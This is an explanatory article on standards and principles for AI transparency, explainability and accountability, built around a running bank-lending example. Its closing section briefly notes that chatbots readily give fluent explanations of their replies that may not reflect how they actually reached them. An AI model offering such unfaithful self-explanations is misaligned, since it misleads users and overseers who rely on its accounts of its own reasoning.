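# Standards for transparency, explainability and accountability in AI: what they share, where they diverge, and whether they change anything

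## What are these standards and what do their key words mean?

Professional societies, standards bodies and governments write standards for transparency, explainability and accountability in artificial intelligence (AI). These standards set out what organisations should disclose about their AI systems, what reasons they should be able to give for the systems' outputs, what records they should keep, and who should answer for any harm a system does. Nearly all date from 2016 or later. They range from a two-page list of principles to European standards with a formal role in EU law. Several of the most legally important standards are still drafts.

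### Why the documents appeared

By the mid-2010s, banks, employers, hospitals and schools were using algorithms to make decisions about individuals or to advise the people who made them. Often nobody could explain a decision to the person it affected. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest educational and scientific computing society, responded in January 2017 with seven principles. Its announcement, *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), linked the rise of automated decisions to growing data collection and more sophisticated algorithms. The statement of principles, which ACM later attached to its *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), attributes opacity to technical, economic and social causes. An algorithm may be hard to explain, disclosure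 may cost too much (for instance by giving away trade secrets), and revealing the input data may violate somebody's privacy. Better methods of explanation can help only with the technical cause, so rules are needed to settle questions such as whether a bank must reveal a trade secret, and to whom.

The best-known technical research effort was Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA formulated it in 2015 and ran it for four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning's 2016 briefing for prospective bidders, divided the work into models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanation, and the psychology of what people accept as an explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*,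 by Gunning and Aha, described the aim as systems that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. An explanation that merely raised people's confidence in a bad model would not meet that aim.

A later set of slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), lists questions a user would want to ask such a system, including why it did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. These are mostly questions that someone who works with the system would ask. A person whose loan application the system rejected shares some of them but also wants to know where to complain, and no explanation method can provide that information.

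Meanwhile, engineers had begun to approach the problem through standards. IEEE is a global professional organisation for engineers, and in 2016 its Standards Association maintained more than 1,100 active standards. In April that year it launched a Global Initiative on ethics in the design of autonomous systems. The initiative invited lawyers, philosophers, economists and health specialists as well as computer scientists, and asked several committees to propose standardisation projects from the start. IEEE later wrote that the initiative aimed to move beyond "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded the technology. One resulting project was IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias. Horizon, a British research institute, reports in *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* that the standard took seven years and was published in January 2025. Two Horizon researchers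 had served as the working group's chair and secretary.

### Four terms and a bank

Transparency means making information about a machine-learning model, such as its purpose, data, limits and performance, available to those who need it. Explainability is the ability of the model, or of a method applied to it, to provide reasons or causes for the model's outputs that a given audience can understand. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model works or what its output means. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must answer for the model's behaviour and can face consequences. These are working definitions. Official documents define several of these terms differently, and some treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms.

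People often use the four words interchangeably, yet the bank could have any one of these qualities without the others. For example, publishing its source code would make the bank considerably more transparent but do little for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. The code describes how a program fits a model to records of past loans and then combines a new applicant's details with the fitted numbers, possibly many thousands of them. Even if the bank released those numbers too, the applicant could at best recompute the score. They still wouldn't know which circumstance counted against the application or what would have to change for it to succeed.

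Now suppose the bank sends a clear letter instead, saying it refused the loan because the applicant's monthly debt payments are too high for the stated income. The applicant replies that the debt figure is somebody else's. The bank says the model came from a software company, and the company says the bank supplied the data. Neither has a duty to review the decision, so nobody is accountable for it, even though the reason given was clear.

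Accountability can be equally ineffective without the records needed to check a decision. The bank may appoint a senior officer who answers to the regulator for every lending decision and whose job is at stake. Suppose a customer complains in March about a refusal from the previous June, but the bank has since retrained the model and kept neither the old version nor the inputs. The officer can apologise, pay compensation or resign, but cannot establish whether the refusal was a mistake or find other applicants affected by the same fault.

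Interpretability is the hardest of the four terms to distinguish from the others. Many lenders have long used scorecards, which assign points based on income, years in a job and missed payments. A loan officer can work through a scorecard by hand, so the model is interpretable to staff even if the bank keeps it secret from customers. Nobody can follow the arithmetic of a large neural network, but a separate method may still list the factors that weighed most in each refusal. The bank then has explanations without an interpretable model. This raises the problem of fidelity, which is how accurately the list reflects what the network computed. The problem hardly arises with a scorecard, because the calculation can itself serve as the explanation.

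### Principles, standards and laws

The documents differ in kind as much as in content, but people often cite them as if they had equal weight. ACM's 2017 statement is a set of principles. Principles express what a profession or a group of governments thinks is right, usually in a few general sentences. An organisation can endorse them without proving anything, and an outsider would find it hard to show that the organisation had broken them.

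A process standard sets out how an organisation should run its affairs. One example is EN 18286, a European standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation. Another is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI in organisations of any size that provide or use it. It also became a European standard this year, according to CEN's *Information technology* (2026). Although the two seem similar, the European Commission asked for EN 18286 because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that EU law requires. IEEE 7003 also concerns process, since it has an organisation record its decisions about bias over a system's life in a document called a bias profile. An auditor who checks the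 bank against a process standard looks mainly at whether it has the right procedures and follows them, so the bank could pass while running a model that nobody can explain.

Standards for a product's properties concern the system itself. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, sets out capabilities and requirements for recording events in an AI system and a model of the information to record, according to its scope in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A tester can examine the bank's software and check whether it logs what it should. IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, is also of this type. The line between process and property is not always sharp. For example, the draft European standard on transparency combines terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, judging by the summary in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A few other documents, such as ISO/IEC 22989,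 mainly define words.

Unlike all of these, laws bind the bank whether or not it agrees to them. The main one here is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which places duties on providers (organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and market it) and on deployers (organisations that use it). It classifies assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that legislators modelled the act on product safety rules, unlike earlier EU laws on digital technology such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. Under product safety rules, the law states the aim and technical standards supply the detail. A provider that follows a standard cited for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

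Besides ACM and IEEE, three bodies write most of these documents. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is a joint committee that two European standards organisations set up in June 2021, chiefly to write standards that support EU law. The same data sheet lists 18 published standards and 35 in development for it. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that publishes voluntary guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023.

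### From proposal to publication

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet before it can claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. If a standard reads "the organisation shall record the model version behind each decision", a bank that keeps no such record cannot claim to conform. If the wording were "should record", the bank still could. Adopting a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

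Some documents contain no requirements. JTC 21 is preparing a technical report on how the standards for the AI Act fit together, and according to the summary in CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will contain neither requirements nor guidance. ISO and IEC also publish technical specifications, which have less consensus behind them than full international standards and often cover methods still in development. Their main document on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, is a technical specification, while their transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, is a full standard. Experts evidently found it easier to agree on what kinds of information can be disclosed about an AI system than on how to explain what it does.

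Standards take a long time to publish, and most stages of the process have their own labels. Somebody proposes a project, or in the European case the Commission requests one. A committee of experts then writes a draft, national standards bodies open it to public enquiry, the committee works through the comments, the members vote on the final text, and the organisation publishes it. At IEEE, a "P" before the number marks a project still under way. CEN-CENELEC uses "prEN" for a draft and "FprEN" for a final draft, while ISO and IEC use "DIS" (draft international standard) and "FDIS" (final draft). These labels are easy to overlook, but they affect how far readers can rely on a document. The cover of the 2025 draft on logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), carries a warning that the text may change and that nobody may refer to it as an international standard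 before publication.

EN 18286 shows how the stages work in practice. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The public enquiry on EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that participating countries had these 12 weeks to vote and comment, and that 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment.

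By then CEN and CENELEC had also decided that if the enquiry on an AI standard had a positive result, they could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this step exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but a standard can be published with known objections still unanswered. EN 18286 still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to the stage record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The process took almost three and a half years from request to citation.

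### The main documents in December 2026

EN 18286 is the only standard finished so far for the AI Act. The rest were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)) and logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)) went out for enquiry in May. The draft on human oversight followed in the summer, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Germany's enquiry on it closed only on 7 October. The international logging standard is further along. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had reached the final draft.

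The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. The rules now apply to the bank's lending model from 2 December 2027.

| Document | Kind | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability | Principles | January 2017 (US), May 2017 (Europe) | Adopted |
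| ACM, Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems | Principles | 2022 | Adopted |
| IEEE 7001-2021, transparency of autonomous systems | Product property | 2021 | Adopted |
| IEEE 7003-2024, algorithmic bias | Process | Published January 2025 | Adopted |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on process | 2023 | Adopted |
| ISO/IEC 22989, concepts and terminology | Vocabulary | 2022 | Adopted |
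| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | Process | 2023; European adoption 2026 | Adopted |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791, treatment of unwanted bias | Technical specification, methods | 2024 | Adopted |
| ISO/IEC 12792, transparency taxonomy | Taxonomy | 2025 | Adopted |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability and interpretability | Technical specification, methods | 2025 | Adopted |
| ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging | Product property | Final draft, June 2026 | **Draft** at the last record (July 2026) |
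| EN 18286, quality management for the AI Act | Process | July 2026 | Adopted; cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Process | Enquiry from May 2026 | **Draft** |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Product property | Enquiry from May 2026 | **Draft** |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Product property, with guidance | In development | **Draft** |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Product property | German enquiry to October 2026 | **Draft** |
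| prEN 18283, managing bias | Process and product property | In development | **Draft** |
| GDPR | Law | 2016 | In force |
| EU AI Act | Law | July 2024, amended July 2026 | In force; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |

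## What do the ACM principles ask for?

ACM's seven principles of 2017 began in a working group on algorithmic accountability in its US Public Policy Council. The Public Policy Council approved them on 12 January, and ACM's European policy committee endorsed the same text on 25 May. *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), reports that ACM's director of public policy told members a joint release would affirm shared support and extend the statement's impact. The principles express the views of these two committees; official ACM policy needs the approval of the ACM Council or its Executive Committee, as ACM notes above its list of European statements.

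Simson Garfinkel and Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, co-chaired the working group that drafted the principles. In *A Peek at Proprietary Algorithms*, Garfinkel traced the principles to "fair information practice", the rules on handling personal data that privacy regulators had developed over the previous 40 years. He described the principles as a framework for thinking about algorithms without limiting their beneficial uses.

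### The seven principles applied to a bank

The list in ACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) fills less than a page. For a bank whose model grants or refuses loans, it comes to roughly this:

| Principle | Who should act, and how firm the wording is | What the bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Owners, designers, builders and users "should be aware" of possible biases and their harm | Teach managers, developers and loan officers how the model could disadvantage some groups |
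| Access and redress | Regulators "should encourage" ways to question decisions and obtain redress | Nothing until its regulator acts; then, let refused applicants challenge the decision |
| Accountability | Institutions "should be held responsible" | Answer for every refusal, explained or not |
| Explanation | Institutions "are encouraged" to explain | If it chooses, describe how the model scores applications and why it refused a particular one |
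| Data provenance | Builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data | Have the developer document the loan records and look for biases in them |
| Auditability | Models, algorithms, data and decisions "should be recorded" | Keep the model version, the inputs and the outcome for each application |
| Validation and testing | Institutions "should use rigorous methods" and test routinely for discriminatory harm | Test the model, document the methods and results, and publish them if it chooses |

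None of the seven principles contains the word "shall", so the bank could not claim conformity with them as it could with a technical standard. The wording also varies in strength. The principle on access and redress is directed at regulators, although a bank could open an appeals desk without waiting for anyone.

Data provenance would probably demand the most thought. The bank's records show who repaid among the people it lent to, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so unfairness in past refusals can pass into the training data without leaving a trace. The ACM principles treat public scrutiny of data as the best chance of correcting such problems, but accept that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the model can justify limiting access to "qualified and authorized individuals". They don't specify who would authorise those individuals.

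Later in 2017, Garfinkel and colleagues explained the principles in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, sometimes in stricter terms than the official text. They wrote that an algorithm's logic, however complex, "must be communicable in human terms", whereas the statement only encourages explanations. They took awareness to mean educating the public about how much decision-making is automated, which would oblige the bank to tell applicants that a model is involved. For validation, they suggested continuous testing with methods from software engineering and computer security, such as rerunning old tests after each change, checking unusual cases and having a team try to make the system fail.

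### Responsible for decisions nobody can explain

The accountability principle makes institutions responsible for algorithmic decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms reached them. If the bank uses a large neural network and its staff cannot work out why it turned down an applicant, the bank is still responsible for the refusal. But it has not breached the explanation principle, which only encourages it to give reasons.

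The drafters wanted to stop organisations from blaming the computer. *An Introduction to Responsible AI* (Baeza-Yates, 2023) describes a bank's automated tool that denies a loan regardless of context, with no person making the final decision, and observes that people then blame the tool instead of the institution. The ACM principle rules out this excuse. But if explanations had been compulsory, the bank might have had to give up its neural network, because nobody could yet explain such models reliably. The article in Communications of the ACM lists how to explain large neural networks to engineers and policymakers among the questions that needed more research.

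Investigators therefore have to rely largely on records and tests instead of explanations. In the earlier example, where an applicant's file contains somebody else's debts, an investigator can find the mistake in the recorded inputs without understanding the network. Comparing refusal rates across groups can similarly expose discrimination. Records and tests work less well when the data are correct but the model is wrong about one person. Group statistics won't reveal the error, and an applicant who has received no reason can't easily say what to dispute.

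*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a guide for developers and product managers, defines accountability differently from ACM, including an obligation to "report, explain, or justify" decisions. A bank that paid compensation but said nothing about its decision would fall short of that definition but might satisfy ACM's. Some US policy analysts prioritized accountability over transparency. *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?* (Stapp 2018) reports that Curt Levey and Ryan Hagemann doubted that calls for more transparent AI would achieve what their advocates wanted, and offered accountability as the better way to balance consumer protection with innovation. ACM's committees also put responsibility ahead of explanation, but they still called for records, without which it would be hard to establish what an institution was responsible for.

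In theory, the pairing also gives the bank a reason to choose a model it can explain, because a bank that is held responsible for its mistakes will want to be able to find them. That incentive exists only if somebody enforces the responsibility, and the phrase "should be held responsible" doesn't specify who.

### What goes wrong in practice

Matthews's *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls* (2020) gives the fullest account of the principles' purpose. She explains that they were meant to make human oversight possible, by letting people inspect a system and compare it with their own ethical standards. She adds that they were not a specific code of ethics, because societies rank values such as individual and collective well-being differently.

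Matthews then described ten "anti-patterns", harmful habits that she saw too often in deployed systems. Several concern data:

- learning from the past without remembering its context
- relying on spurious correlations
- learning from people without allowing for malicious ones
- reusing a system in a setting its makers never anticipated
- using inaccurate data
- using the data at hand instead of the data the task needs

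The other four are resisting outside review, failing to measure social impact, giving humans the wrong role in decisions, and providing transparency without saying who is accountable.

Matthews bases her case for redress partly on E-Verify, a US system for checking whether people may legally work. It does not use AI, but it shows how much damage bad records can do. She cites an estimate that, because of errors, legal workers lost about 130,000 jobs between 2006 and 2016 and started another 580,000 late. Many of the errors persisted because employers never gave workers the chance to challenge the result. She therefore counts letting people inspect and correct their own input data as an important level of explainability. A bank could let customers do this even if nobody understands its model, which partly fills the gap that the explanation principle leaves.

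Matthews describes resistance to review of software that New York City used to match DNA samples to suspects. For years, defence experts could not see its source code. In a court-protected review, an expert later found that the software was of poor quality and used undisclosed methods that discarded data that might have helped the defence. In Idaho, officials first claimed trade secrecy when asked about cuts in Medicaid benefits. Forced disclosure later revealed wrong input data and basic statistical flaws in the formula. In both cases, secrecy had hidden errors that outsiders could find once they had access, though selected cases cannot show how common such errors are.

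Matthews also doubted the value of having a person approve every decision. She thought staff might do more good by investigating reports of errors, if they had the power to change outcomes and were rewarded for finding bugs. Organisations could pay for this with the money that automation saves on labour, she thought. At the bank, some loan officers would move from confirming the system's decisions to reopening disputed refusals.

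### The nine principles of 2022

Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) led the revision of ACM's principles, which its US and European committees issued jointly in October 2022 as the *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*. The nine principles cover transparency; accountability and responsibility; interpretability and explainability; people's ability to contest and audit decisions; maintenance over a system's life; security and privacy; minimising harm; environmental impact; and the legitimacy and competency of the system's builders. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist then at Northeastern University, had noticed that the earlier statement had "transparency" in its title but no transparency principle, as he pointed out in a 2024 keynote transcribed in PyCon DE's *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*.

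The principle of legitimacy and competency is the most significant addition, because it concerns whether an organisation should build the system at all. Designers need explicit authorisation, expertise in the field, a scientific basis for the intended use, and acceptance by the people the system affects. A footnote rules out projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from photographs of faces. In the keynote, Baeza-Yates added that nobody should audit an illegitimate system, because the audit would lend it legitimacy.

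Baeza-Yates also applied this thinking to banks, which may refuse a new graduate credit because young people on average are riskier. He objected that no science justifies treating individuals as averages. Taken strictly, his objection would count against simple scorecards as much as neural networks, and against most lending by humans too. The 2022 statement is more moderate, listing credit among the regulated areas that call for more transparency.

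Under the principle of minimising harm, organisations should routinely assess their systems' impact and, where possible, train on measures of actual performance and not only on past decisions. The bank would train its model on whether borrowers repaid, and not only on whom its loan officers used to approve. Under the environmental principle, developers should report estimated carbon emissions and keep them reasonable for the accuracy the task needs, though this would hardly matter for a bank's scorecard.

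The 2017 explanation principle already covered both an algorithm's procedures and its specific decisions. Baeza-Yates and Matthews use "interpretability" for explaining the procedures, such as how the bank's model turns an application into a score, and "explainability" for explaining a specific decision, such as why the bank refused one applicant. Their sense of interpretability is narrower than the usual one. The statement also distinguishes explanations from "after-the-fact rationalizations" that do not reflect the evidence or process behind a decision. A refusal letter would be a rationalisation if its reasons were plausible but played no part in the score. Managers are still only "encouraged" to produce information about procedures and decisions.

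Under the revised accountability principle, organisations should still answer for decisions they cannot explain. They should now also answer for the entire system as they deploy it, not just its separate parts. A bank, for example, could no longer refer a complaint to its software supplier and consider the matter closed. An organisation that detects a problem should also document how it will fix it and under what circumstances it would suspend the model.

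The committees left most trade-offs to the professionals who apply the principles, but gave them some guidance. Transparency should increase with a system's impact. The importance of different error rates varies by field, so the most accurate configuration is rarely the best. Secrecy can still justify restricting access to qualified people, but it should not be used to justify limiting third-party scrutiny. The 2017 text lacked this restriction. The statement also urges developers to remove contract terms that discourage the publication of test results. Matthews had criticised such terms in 2020.

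In 2020 Matthews wrote that there were "often" trade-offs between explainability and accuracy. The 2022 statement says that in many cases there is no trade-off, but cites no evidence. For a lender, the practical lesson is to compare an interpretable model with an opaque one before assuming that the opaque one predicts defaults better. The statement also warns that a wrong explanation can be worse than no explanation.

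The 2022 text is firmer about what should happen before deployment. Developers should carry out extensive impact assessments, and legal and ethical assessments "must" confirm that the risks are proportionate to the problem. Systems with a critical impact on life and well-being should be independently verified. In a footnote, the committees urge designers to produce enough evidence of reliability for people to use a system responsibly, so that users do not have to take its reliability on trust. Baeza-Yates rejects the phrase "trustworthy AI" for the same reason, comparing it to an airline advertising "trustworthy aviation". The committees did not specify how much evidence is enough.

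### Later statements

In June 2023 the committees issued principles for generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, code and other content. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) summarises them. Four new principles cover limits on use, ownership, control of personal data, and the ability to correct errors. The committees adapted four of the 2022 principles, including transparency and auditability, and reaffirmed the other five unchanged. Accountability and explainability were among those five, so the principles for generative AI also treat responsibility as firm and explanation as optional.

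ACM's *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023) announced the US committee's October 2023 statement on tools that try to detect AI-generated content. A draft published by ACM SIGAI was unusually definite that no available detector was reliable enough to be the sole basis for a life-altering decision. A bank that refused a loan only because a detector had flagged the applicant's letter would have gone against that advice. The European committee's list, which runs to June 2025, includes comments on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a brief on the AI Act's environmental provisions, but no successor to the nine principles.

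### The missing test

Critics can fairly object that principles like these are too easy to endorse. Suppose the bank finds that its model approves 70% of applicants from one group and 60% from another with similar incomes. The principles contain no threshold for when this gap counts as discriminatory harm, no test for whether the bank's methods were "rigorous", and no penalty if it ignores the result. *Algorithmic Accountability*, a primer from the US research institute Data & Society, argues more generally that without enforceable mechanisms, little can be known about how algorithmic decisions affect civil rights. Good intentions may not make up for the lack of enforcement, since researchers found no measurable change in software developers' decisions when they showed them ACM's Code of Ethics.

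Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the US council in 2017, acknowledged in ACM's announcement that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased algorithms, but said they would keep professionals alert to the ways bias gets in. When ACM (2022) released the revised list, it argued that a single approach for all systems would be ineffective because so much depends on context. Together with Matthews's point about oversight, this is a good reason for ACM not to set thresholds. An acceptable gap in approval rates depends on the loan, the applicants and the law, and a society of computer scientists has no special authority to set it.

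The ACM principles are weaker on enforcement. The bank could keep perfect records that nobody ever examines. Some evidence suggests that people have found the principles useful. Garfinkel reported that a start-up called Legal Robot built its public transparency report around them, and ACM recommended them to NIST in 2021 as a foundation for the agency's risk framework. Neither example shows that anyone outside an organisation gained the power to inspect its systems.

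The drafters looked to governments for that power. The 2022 statement leaves liability to law and argues that companies cannot be expected to balance public risks against their own interests without help. It also calls on policymakers to require audit trails. BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023) reports that by July 2023 drafters of the generative AI principles were saying that certain high-risk uses needed regulation in the United States. The 2017 article in Communications of the ACM also allowed for self-regulation, but only once an industry agreed on relevant standards, and it offered the seven principles as a contribution to writing them.

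## How do standards turn transparency into something measurable?

ACM's principles don't tell the bank how much it has to disclose, and most ethical guidelines for AI share this weakness. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle, and criticises such documents for defining it vaguely. These researchers helped to draft IEEE 7001, which rates a system's transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of people. Other standards instead list the information that an organisation should disclose.

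IEEE published the standard in March 2022, and it is free to read. It covers vehicles, care robots, chatbots and medical recommendation systems, and the data used to train them (IEEE, 2022). It focuses particularly on systems that could cause harm, including economic harm. The 2021 draft also named loan recommendation systems, so the bank's model clearly falls within the standard's scope.

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular person. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. By this definition, the bank's source code would not be transparent to most refused applicants. The draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

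Like IEEE's work, DS/PAS 2500-1, a Danish specification from 2020, tries to grade transparency. Organisations can use its method to self-assess a system's level of transparency and to set requirements.

### Who needs to know what

Users need to be able to predict what a system will do and to trust it no more than it deserves. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a vulnerable person who lives with a care robot and should easily be able to learn what the robot does and why.

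The general public and bystanders may never have chosen to use the system, but they encounter it on streets and in hospitals. They also take part in debates about which systems are acceptable, so they need a basic understanding of how the technology works.

Safety certification agencies have to judge whether a system is fit for use. They check whether it works as specified (verification) and whether the specification suits the purpose (validation), so they need technical documents and test evidence that would mean little to most users.

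Incident investigators work backwards from an accident, so they need a record of events and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* points out that the simple recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why.

Lawyers and expert witnesses interpret the investigators' findings for a court or an insurer. They also need information about the company, such as whether it had a proper quality management system and had considered the ethical risks of its product.

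### The levels

The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add. It deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice, and some depended on unfinished research. For each level, the assessor decides only whether the feature is demonstrably present.

These are the levels for users, in the shortened version for robots that Winfield and colleagues published from the draft:

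| Level | What the robot's users get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's last action in text or speech |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function |
| 5 | Not defined |

A designer can skip levels here, for instance by providing a simulation but no written manual. But the levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements. At level 3 the log must also include high-level decisions and follow an existing open or industry standard, and at level 4 it must include the reasons for those decisions.

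For the four groups other than users, the range runs as follows:

| Group | Lowest level | Highest level that Winfield and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|
| General public and bystanders | The system is hard to mistake for anything but a machine and identifies itself | Level 2: visible signs of where the sensors are, and public information about what data the system stores and why |
| Certification agencies | Documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system | Source code, everything needed to repeat the tests, and details of any training data |
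| Incident investigators | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | Level 5: tools for visualising a log that includes the reasons for decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management | Level 4: complete audit trails for quality management, ethical risk assessment and ethical governance |

### From specification to assessment

Before building a system, a company can write a System Transparency Specification that sets a target level for each group. Once the system exists, an assessor can carry out a System Transparency Assessment, which records the levels the system reaches and the evidence for each.

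Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with nextVac, a fictional company that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. Its staff visit healthcare sites, talk to managers and cleaning contractors, and choose the levels. Users will get a manual and an interactive online guide, but no "why" function, because the robot will have only a few behaviours and will signal them with lights and sounds. Investigators will get a log at level 3. The company considers level 4 unnecessary for a simple machine that doesn't learn.

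Writing down why a higher level is unnecessary is one of the more useful steps, because an outsider can then dispute the reason. The company uses the specification to design the product, then carries out an ethical risk assessment of the design, which may lead it to revise both the specification and the design.

The example assessment covers a different fictional product, RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes, and level 2 for each expert group. An earlier risk assessment had found that the bear kept no log of events, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the designers have since added one.

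Neither example has both a target and a result. To see how a gap would emerge, suppose that nextVac builds a prototype and asks an independent engineer to assess it:

| Group | Specified | Reached by the prototype | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 | Interactive guide |
| General public | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Nothing |
| Certification agencies | 3 | 2 | Simulation of the robot |
| Incident investigators | 3 | 2 | Record of high-level decisions; standard log format |
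| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | 4 | Nothing |

The engineer compares the target with the result for each group and lists the missing features as work to do. Most of this is ordinary engineering, but the log format is harder. Winfield and colleagues note that no logging standard yet existed for robots in general, although at least one was in draft. In 2021, nextVac could therefore have specified a level it could not reach. The international logging standard now in final draft might eventually fill this gap for AI software.

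Winfield and colleagues call P7001 a process standard because it leaves the engineering to the designer. For most stakeholder groups, though, the assessor looks for features of the product or its documents. Only the levels for lawyers mainly concern how the company runs itself.

### Scoring the bank's model

Suppose the bank uses a neural network from a software company. Its loan officers have a manual, and a screen on which they can change an applicant's income or debts and see the new score. The application form states that a computer model will assess the application. Applying the robot levels to lending takes some judgement, but the result would be roughly this:

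| Group | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Users (loan officers) | Manual; screen for trying out changes; no reasons for individual scores | 1 and 4 |
| General public | Notice on the form; web page on what data the bank stores and why | 1 and 2 |
| Certification agencies (the regulator) | Description of the model and its validation; no source code | 2 |
| Incident investigators | Dated record of inputs, officers' actions and outcomes, in the bank's own format | 2 |
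| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management; no ethical risk assessment | 1 |

In 2021, a "what would you do if…?" function was beyond the state of the art in robotics, but with a lending model the officer can do it by changing a number and rerunning the model. Explaining a particular score is much harder. The bank therefore reaches the highest defined level for users even though it can't give anybody the reason for a refusal. The order of the levels reflects how hard the functions are to build into a robot, and it doesn't hold for every kind of system.

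It is also unclear which group the refused applicant belongs to. If only loan officers count as users, the applicant is a member of the public, who can expect to learn that a machine is involved and what data it stores. The levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for the public don't include a reason for a decision. If the applicant counts as a user, they should also have the manual and the screen, and a bank that gives these only to its staff would score 0 for that applicant. One assessor could therefore give a model 4 and another could give it 0. The standard suits a care robot better in this respect, because the person who uses the robot is also the person it affects.

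The record available to investigators depends as much on the bank's practices as on the software. In the earlier example, the score for investigators would be 0 because the bank had retrained its model and kept neither the old version nor the inputs.

### What a score means

The levels mostly measure whether a feature is present. A clear manual and a confusing one can both earn level 1, although the draft recommends that manuals follow an existing standard on instructions for use. The problem is more serious at level 3, because a "why" function might give reasons that played no part in the decision. The draft's definition of transparency rules this out by requiring honest information, but the levels give the assessor no method for measuring how faithfully an explanation reflects the decision. A system could easily pass, since almost any chatbot today will produce a fluent answer when a user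 asks why it gave a certain reply, whether or not the answer is accurate.

The drafters knew that explanations could introduce errors. They debated whether a plain log was enough or whether the system should also interpret its own behaviour for the reader, which might add bias. They also cited a 2020 study in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. A higher level of transparency is therefore not always better. It can also conflict with privacy. For example, some of the teddy bear's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owned it.

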